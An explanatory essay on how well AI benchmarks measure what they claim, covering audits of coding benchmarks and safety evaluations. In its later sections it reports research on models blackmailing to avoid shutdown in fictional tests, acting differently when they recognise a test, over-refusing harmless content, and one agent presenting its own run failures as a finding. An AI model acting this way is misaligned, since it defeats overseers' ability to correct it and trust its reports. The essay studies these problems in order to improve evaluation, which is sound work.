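Difficulty matters because earlier studies found that agents do worse on more complex fixes. Suppose an agent solves 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. It will score 78% on a benchmark where four-fifths of the tasks are easy and 54% on one where only two-fifths are. Without difficulty labels, readers could mistake the 24-point gap for a difference between two kinds of programming skill.

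Berndt and colleagues say they identified potential threats "without establishing that any benchmark is invalid". They did not systematically examine how each benchmark's creators had validated it, so some of the evidence that seems to be missing may exist. They plan to investigate which abilities the scores reflect, and they would like future benchmarks to show how an agent's changes affect a codebase over the long term.

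### Audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. It contains 500 tasks, which people had checked to remove tests that would reject valid fixes. Epoch AI later estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed.

In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Academic researchers had been raising similar concerns about the SWE-bench family. Berndt and colleagues cite studies of weak tests, memorized solutions, and issues that don't match the code changes paired with them.

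A few flawed tasks matter most for the best models, as with the mistakes in GSM8K's answer key. If 7% of the tasks are impossible, they account for at most 18% of the failures of an agent that scores 60%, but for up to 70% of the failures of one that scores 90%. Further progress on such a benchmark may come mostly from guessing or remembering what the flawed tests require.

SWE-bench Pro turned out to have more flawed tasks than Epoch AI had estimated for its predecessor. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks. The leading models' pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated each one by running tests and reading the repository, and a researcher made the final judgement. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed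 each flagged task.

The first group of reviewers found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public set) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. Some tests were too strict, like the one that demands the words "day out of range". Some prompts left out requirements that the tests enforced, or pointed towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests covered too little, so incomplete fixes could pass. The engineers judged this the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

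Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher. It could also be lower, because reviewers who see only suspicious tasks may be too ready to find fault. However, the engineers formed a first judgement before they consulted the filter's analysis.

A score of 80.3% means a model passed about 587 of the 731 tasks. If 219 were broken, only 512 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 75 broken ones. Its accuracy on the sound tasks could be anywhere from 72% to 100%.

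Weak tests probably don't explain all of those passes. By the engineers' count, there were 482 sound tasks, so the model passed at least 105 broken ones, but weak tests were the main fault in only about 69. By the agents' count, it passed at least 56 broken tasks, and weak tests were the main fault in about 30. The model therefore seems to have passed dozens of tasks whose prompts or tests were faulty in other ways. It may have happened to make the choice the tests required, or have memorized the original change. Some reviewers may also have underestimated what a capable programmer could infer from the repository.

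OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro and called for new benchmarks written by experienced developers. It said that tests from real pull requests are often too strict because they were written to check one particular change. Berndt and colleagues studied nine benchmarks, which did not include SWE-bench Verified. Of the three reports they used, only the one on Claude Opus 5.5 includes SWE-bench Pro. Scale AI published a second version of the SWE-bench Pro dataset in 2026.

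Several newer benchmarks are designed to prevent contamination. DeepSWE uses tasks written from scratch, SWE-bench Pro keeps some of its repositories private, and Vibe Code Bench withholds half of its tasks. But secrecy makes a benchmark harder to check. Berndt and colleagues could not analyse FrontierCode's task attributes because its dataset is not public, and outsiders could not repeat OpenAI's audit on tasks they cannot see.

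*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes a rule that would help: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Leaderboard operators would publish audit results, any hidden test requirements, their checks for leaked answers, and a second score on the cleaner tasks. For SWE-bench Pro, the second score would replace the range of 72% to 100% with a single figure. Benchmarks in general still lack much of this information. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) announced that Epoch AI had rated one newly reviewed benchmark as verified and three as flawed, while four others lacked enough information for a verdict.

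### Would maintainers merge the code?

Maintainers may reject code even if it passes sound tests. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, recruited four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch, and they either accepted it or asked for changes.

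Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human patches that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

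The published averages imply that the maintainers accepted a little under 40% of the patches that had passed, or about 56% after the adjustment. But the adjustment is uncertain, because the 68% figure it uses comes from only 47 patches and has a margin of error of about 13 points. If the unadjusted rate is 38%, the adjusted rate could be anywhere from 47% (0.38/0.81) to 69% (0.38/0.55). METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. Even at the upper end, maintainers would reject nearly a third of the patches that passed.

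Other features of the study could bias its results in either direction. The maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, which would raise the human baseline and make the models look worse. But METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the models' patches easier to accept. The models had only one attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after feedback. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

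The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches help show which claims the scores can support. Some patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, so wrong solutions had passed the tests. Others worked but were wordy or didn't follow the project's conventions. The second kind of rejection is evidence against the claim that a model is good at software engineering, but not against the claim that it can fix bugs.

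Models with similar pass rates also differed in code quality, which would matter to a company that planned to maintain the code for years. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on nearly the same number of tasks (61, 60 and 63 of 95), but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than the Claude models on code quality.

It is less clear whether the gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance rates is growing. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the acceptance rate rose faster than the test score.

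The tests were also a poor guide to usefulness in an earlier study. In early 2025, METR found that AI tools slowed down experienced open-source developers, even though the best models could solve 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The later results make this slightly less surprising, because the developers may have had to repair code that would have passed a benchmark.

All five models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the human patches in METR's sample changed only about 17 lines on average. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tests newer models on larger tasks and builds maintainers' standards into the scoring. In its FrontierCode benchmark, maintainers write the criteria, including some for code quality, and a patch that fails an essential criterion scores zero. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced stricter criteria and larger tasks from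 more repositories in October 2026, and the scores fell:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |

The ranking of these six models changed only because SWE-2 fell from third place to last, which fits Hardt's view that rankings are more stable than scores. But Claude Opus 5.5's lead over Muse Wonder grew from 7.6 points to 21.2. Someone deciding whether the better model is worth a higher price would draw different conclusions from the two versions. Since Cognition changed the tasks and the criteria together, the scores don't show which change caused the larger gap.

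FrontierCode also measures only indirectly whether maintainers would merge the code, because automated checks and a language model apply the criteria. Somebody would have to compare their results with the judgments of maintainers who read the same patches. Cognition sells a coding agent, which is another reason to want an independent comparison.

### A tie on the index and a 17-point gap at work

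Epoch AI compared models on its own work, which includes designing graphics, analysing data and planning research as well as coding. Staff graded the results against the standards they apply to human employees. In October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, each meeting an average of 65% of the criteria.

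Hong and colleagues still consider a score of 65% a failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Anyone who took GPT-NeoX's score in the letter format as evidence that the model had no scientific knowledge made a similar mistake.

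In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models, including two newer ones. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. No model met the employee standard on any task, partly because Epoch AI had already removed a simple chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do well enough.

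The comparison tests criterion validity, with the index as the predictor and the graded work as the criterion. If the index predicted this work perfectly, two models with the same score would do it equally well. These two did not, so an employer with similar work could not rely on the index to choose between them.

But one pair of models says little about how well the index predicts work in general. Suppose that across many models the index correlates at 0.8 with work scores, and that work scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. Among models with the same index score, the standard deviation would still be

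15 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 9 points,

and the difference between two such models would have a standard deviation of 9 × √2, or about 12.7. If the scores are normally distributed, about 18% of tied pairs would then differ by 17 points or more. A gap of this size is therefore compatible with an index that predicts work quite well.

A small number of tasks also makes the gap uncertain. If there were 11 tasks, as in October, and the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% confidence interval for an average difference of 17 points would run from about zero to 34.

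*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index when it came out and Fable 5.1 scored 164. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) later reported a score of 174 for Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra is roughly level with Fable 5.2, so both companies' models must have gained several points between the two rounds. Yet OpenAI's model averaged 65% on Epoch AI's work in both rounds, while Anthropic's improved by 17 points. If the tasks and the grading were comparable, OpenAI's gains on benchmarks did not carry over to this work.

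One possible reason is that a single index hides differences in what models are good at. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra did better than Fable 5.1 in mathematics but worse in software engineering, so work that resembles software engineering might favour the Claude models. The same two models tied on Epoch AI's tasks in October, however, so this is not the whole explanation.

More tasks from Epoch AI would make the estimate more precise, but they would still reflect one research group's house style and standards, and another organisation might rank the models differently. The percentage of criteria met also doesn't directly measure time saved, particularly if models meet the easy criteria and miss the hard ones.

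The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, including architecture, animation, data analysis and web applications. Human evaluators compare an agent's work on real freelance projects with what a paid professional delivered, and a project counts as a success only if the agent's version is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index began and that Claude Fable 5, which preceded Fable 5.2, reached 15.8%. The newer models also ran with better agent software, so better models may not account for the whole increase.

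A success rate of 15.8% is closer to meeting 65% or 82% of the criteria than it looks, because a project succeeds only if it meets every requirement. If a project has ten requirements and an agent independently meets each one 82% of the time, it will meet all ten in about 14% of projects (0.82¹⁰). A client who needs a finished product would reject most of the work, but one who can easily fix the last requirement may still find it useful.

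## Benchmarks of safety and alignment

Epoch AI could compare benchmark scores with real work because its staff could grade the work. A developer who claims that a new model is harmless, honest or fair has nothing similar to grade. People disagree about what these words mean, the behaviour they worry about is rare, and the claim is about what the model will do.

Bean and colleagues found contested definitions in many kinds of benchmark. Definitions of fairness can also be impossible to satisfy at the same time, as the dispute over COMPAS showed. *Benchmark suites instead of leaderboards for evaluating AI fairness* argues that nobody can build the "most fair" model, because different applications involve different considerations. For example, a diagnostic model should often take a patient's sex into account, while a model that screens job applicants should not.

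Rare behaviour is a problem even when everyone agrees on the definition. Suppose a model behaves well in all 1,000 trials of a test. The highest failure rate *p* that is reasonably compatible with this result satisfies

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05,

which gives about 0.3%. In a service with a million conversations a day, that would allow 3,000 failures daily. The calculation also assumes that the trials are a random sample of future use, which safety tests almost never are.

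### Faulty items and missing harms

*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett et al., 2021) examined four benchmarks of stereotyping, which use pairs of sentences that should differ only in the group they mention or in whether they express a stereotype. It found that the benchmarks' creators often had not said clearly what they were measuring, and that many pairs were faulty. Some changed several things at once, some contained grammatical mistakes, and some did not express a meaningful stereotype.

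In an invented example, a model may assign a higher probability to "Norwegians eat a lot of salmon" than to "Brazilians eat a lot of salmon". This could simply reflect knowledge of what people eat, and it is hard to say whom it harms.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests of gender and race bias from the same benchmark agreed better than two tests of gender bias from different benchmarks. Agreement depended more on the benchmark's design than on the kind of bias, which is a method effect of the sort Campbell and Fiske looked for. Benchmarks of refusal also often agreed poorly with each other, as did benchmarks of recognising unsafe content. The researchers do not conclude that these benchmarks are badly made, because safety concepts may have several parts that don't vary together.

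Some scoring rules cover only half of the construct. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, in which a model reads records of AI agents' actions and decides whether they are unsafe. Its main metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets

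F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.69. That is higher than five of the 21 real models, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

AgentHarm gives agents harmful tasks and lowers their safety score as they complete more of each task, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails looks safe. The small Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of 18 models. It also labelled 96% of R-Judge's harmless records unsafe. *Over-refusal* benchmarks, which test whether models refuse harmless requests, are partly meant to catch such excessive caution. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, models that did better on refusal tended to do worse on over-refusal.

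In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for risks that their designers had specified in advance. 79% used a pass rate as their main or only metric, which can give a rude joke the same weight as instructions for building a weapon. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those justified the levels.

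Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how often users make such requests. They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. The last column below applies their formula to their data.

| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Requests not refused, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
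| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

(Yu and colleagues report about 1,150 for violence and 120 for sexual content, but these figures do not follow from their formula and reverse the order of the two categories.) The refusal rates differ by at most 17 points, but the expected numbers differ by a factor of about 800. The estimates assume that users' requests are as easy to refuse as the benchmark's. They also leave out severity, so the smallest number in the table could still represent the worst harm.

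### Do safety scores track general capability?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks have discriminant validity or mostly measure how capable a model is. If they mostly measure capability, a developer can train a larger model and present the higher score as progress on safety, a practice the researchers call safetywashing.

In "Safetywashing" (2024), Ren et al. collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU. The first principal component, which captured 71% of the variance, became each model's capability score. They then adjusted the scores on every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer, and calculated their rank correlation with the capability scores. They treated correlations below 0.40 as low; for comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675.

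| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, answer given in the text | Answers questions about social groups correctly | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
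| CrowS-Pairs | Does not favour stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts meant to defeat its safeguards | −0.31 |
| BBQ, answer not given in the text | Does not guess from stereotypes | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge that is useful for weapons | −0.88 |

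Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. These included tests of moral knowledge, truthfulness and human preference, but not most tests of bias and resistance to jailbreaks.

The name TruthfulQA can mislead readers into treating its scores as a measure of honesty. A statement is truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. Comparing answers with a key can only test whether they are truthful, so a model that knows more facts will score higher even if it is no more honest.

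A scoring rule can also produce the correlation. *Calibration* means that a forecaster who says "70% likely" is right 70% of the time. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, adds calibration error to a second term that depends on accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. An overconfident model that is right 90% of the time but assigns 100% confidence to every answer gets a better score, 0.10. Across language models, Brier scores correlated at 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure that isolates calibration error correlated at only 0.20.

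Passing this test is weak evidence that a benchmark is valid. CrowS-Pairs passed, although it is one of the four benchmarks in which Blodgett and colleagues found faulty pairs, and random scores would pass too. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation does not establish quality. A correlation estimated from 26 models is also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.29 runs from about −0.1 to 0.6, even if the models are independent.

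A benchmark that correlates negatively with capability is hard to use for safetywashing, because more capable models score worse on it. But a strong negative correlation still means that the benchmark is hardly separate from capability. WMDP's correlation is −0.88, which is unsurprising for a test of scientific knowledge with the scoring reversed.

### Later results, and a reply

The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. Wang and colleagues compared newer ones, using MMLU and GPQA to measure capability. Among 21 models, capability correlated at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, but the correlation weakened to −0.16 when they expanded the sample to 40 models. The correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks rose from 0.08 to 0.34. Neither change was clearly larger than chance would explain, so a correlation measured in one set of models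 is a poor predictor of the correlation in another.

The choice of metric also affected how strongly R-Judge results correlated with MMLU. For the same answers, F1 scores correlated with MMLU at 0.76, but the share of harmless records that models correctly recognised correlated at only 0.16.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* supports part of Ren and colleagues' conclusion. Benchmarks of ethics and bias correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others of their own kind. BBQ accuracy, often the only bias result that companies report for new models, was more closely related to reasoning than to bias. In one BBQ question, Maria and John go to the gym together and the model has to say who is strong. The question doesn't include enough information to tell, so a model that answers "John" may be biased or may reason badly. OR-Bench, a benchmark of over-refusal, correlated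 more strongly with its own kind than with capability benchmarks, by a wide margin.

A good reply to the charge of safetywashing is that safety and capability may really improve together. A model that makes fewer mistakes will recommend fewer dangerous doses of medicine. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems may cause fewer accidents. If a benchmark measures a real safety property and its scores correlate with capability, they expect that property to improve as models become more capable, and they advise safety researchers to work on something else.

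Their correlations are therefore better evidence of who deserves credit for a higher score than of what the benchmark measures. Adjusting the scores for capability would not establish what it measures because, like adjusting for model size, it can remove real improvements. Researchers could instead apply a safety method to one model and check whether its safety score rises while its capability stays the same. Ren and colleagues doubt that people will keep to such comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular.

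Even a real improvement in one property doesn't make a model safer overall. An increase in capability that prevents mistakes can also give a malicious user better help.

### Training on the test

A developer can also raise a safety score by training on situations like those in the test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using tests that place a model in fictional dilemmas. In one, a company is about to shut the model down, and the model can blackmail an employee to prevent it. In the others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

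They trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and measured how often each misbehaved across the three tests.

| Training material | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its values | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
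| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on dilemmas like those in the test reduced misbehaviour on the test, but not on separate automated audits covering other situations. The model trained on advice did best on the audits' overall measure of misbehaviour, although its training was much less like the test. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

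The advice format alone was not enough. Claude also rewrote each answer to follow the principles more closely, and without that step the model still misbehaved 19% of the time, so the quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered more than the setting. The audits are also Anthropic's own, and Anthropic describes evaluations like Petri, its open-source auditing tool, as "only proxies for real-world misalignment".

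A model's score can rise without any change in the construct the test is meant to measure, because its behaviour on the test depends both on its general tendencies and on what it has learned about that kind of scenario. Training on near copies of the test scenarios can change what it has learned about them without changing its general tendencies. Cronbach and Meehl noted that coaching could likewise improve pupils' test scores without improving their schoolwork.

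Such training also makes the test less informative. Suppose 80% of well-behaved models and 20% of badly behaved ones would pass before the training. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model is well behaved by four. If 99% and 95% would pass after the training, a pass multiplies those odds by only 1.04. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on similar dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not receive that training.

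### When a model recognises the test

Models may also behave differently because they can tell they are being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. They measured the chance that a model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.50, and the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. In all three families of closed models, the newest model did best.

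These figures show what models can do when asked directly, but models may not consider the question unless asked. Li and colleagues also had to assume that the models answered honestly, and they used public transcripts that may not resemble a company's actual traffic. But a model can distinguish a test from real use without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it examined differed between test prompts and real-use prompts.

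The evidence on whether models act on this recognition is mixed. According to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), several studies, including *Evaluation Faking* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), have linked spontaneous remarks about being tested to more refusals and inflated safety scores. In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features related to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more. This suggests that recognition had improved its behaviour, although suppressing those features may have had other effects.

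*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link between recognising a test and changing behaviour in 37 open models. However, OpenAI says test recognition has already influenced the results of some alignment tests, and one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model it was testing seemed to recognise the evaluation.

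Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but misbehaves in 5% of other situations. If it recognises 80% of tests, evaluators would measure a misbehaviour rate of 1%. If its successor has the same tendencies but recognises 96% of tests, they would measure 0.2%. The successor would look five times safer in testing, even though it would misbehave just as often in deployment.

In this example, the ability to recognise tests is a source of construct-irrelevant variance. It could also make safety scores rise with capability even though safety had not improved, and Ren and colleagues could not have detected this from their correlations. It can also make safety scores too low. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave worse in a test because it treats its actions as having no real consequences.

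### What a claim of safety requires

"This model passed this test" needs little support beyond an accurate report of the test. Each broader claim needs further evidence.

| Claim | Additional evidence |
|---|---|
| The model passed this test | The score, the version of the model, the settings and the number of trials |
| It rarely does a particular harmful thing in situations of this kind | A clear definition, sound items, scoring that penalises both kinds of error, and new situations that nobody used in training |
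| It will rarely do so in actual use | Realistic tests, checks for whether the model recognises them, and an estimate of how often such situations arise |
| The model is safe | All of this for every serious harm, weighted by severity, plus a search for harms nobody listed, a stated level of acceptable risk and monitoring after release |

Kutasov and colleagues similarly write that a rate of 0% on their tests does not guarantee safety in all situations. Anyone making the last claim also has to state for whom and under what conditions the model is safe, because a model that is safe for drafting letters may not be safe when it has access to a hospital's computers.

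For the third claim, Anthropic considers whether the situation in an audit could plausibly arise in real use and whether the model would behave the same way there. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* proposes simulating a model's deployment to estimate how often it will misbehave. This could estimate the frequency better than a set of deliberately difficult prompts. The paper still recommends such prompts for rare, serious failures, which a simulation of ordinary use might never produce.

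The best evidence would compare test results with behaviour after release, as Alaa and colleagues compared MedQA with hospital cases. OpenAI came closer to this after incidents with a model that worked on long tasks. It paused the model's internal deployment, built tests from the failures it had observed, and reports that improving the model's results on those tests led to safer behaviour in use. This is evidence of criterion validity, but OpenAI also added monitoring and other safeguards, which may explain the improvement. Such tests also cover only failures that have already happened.
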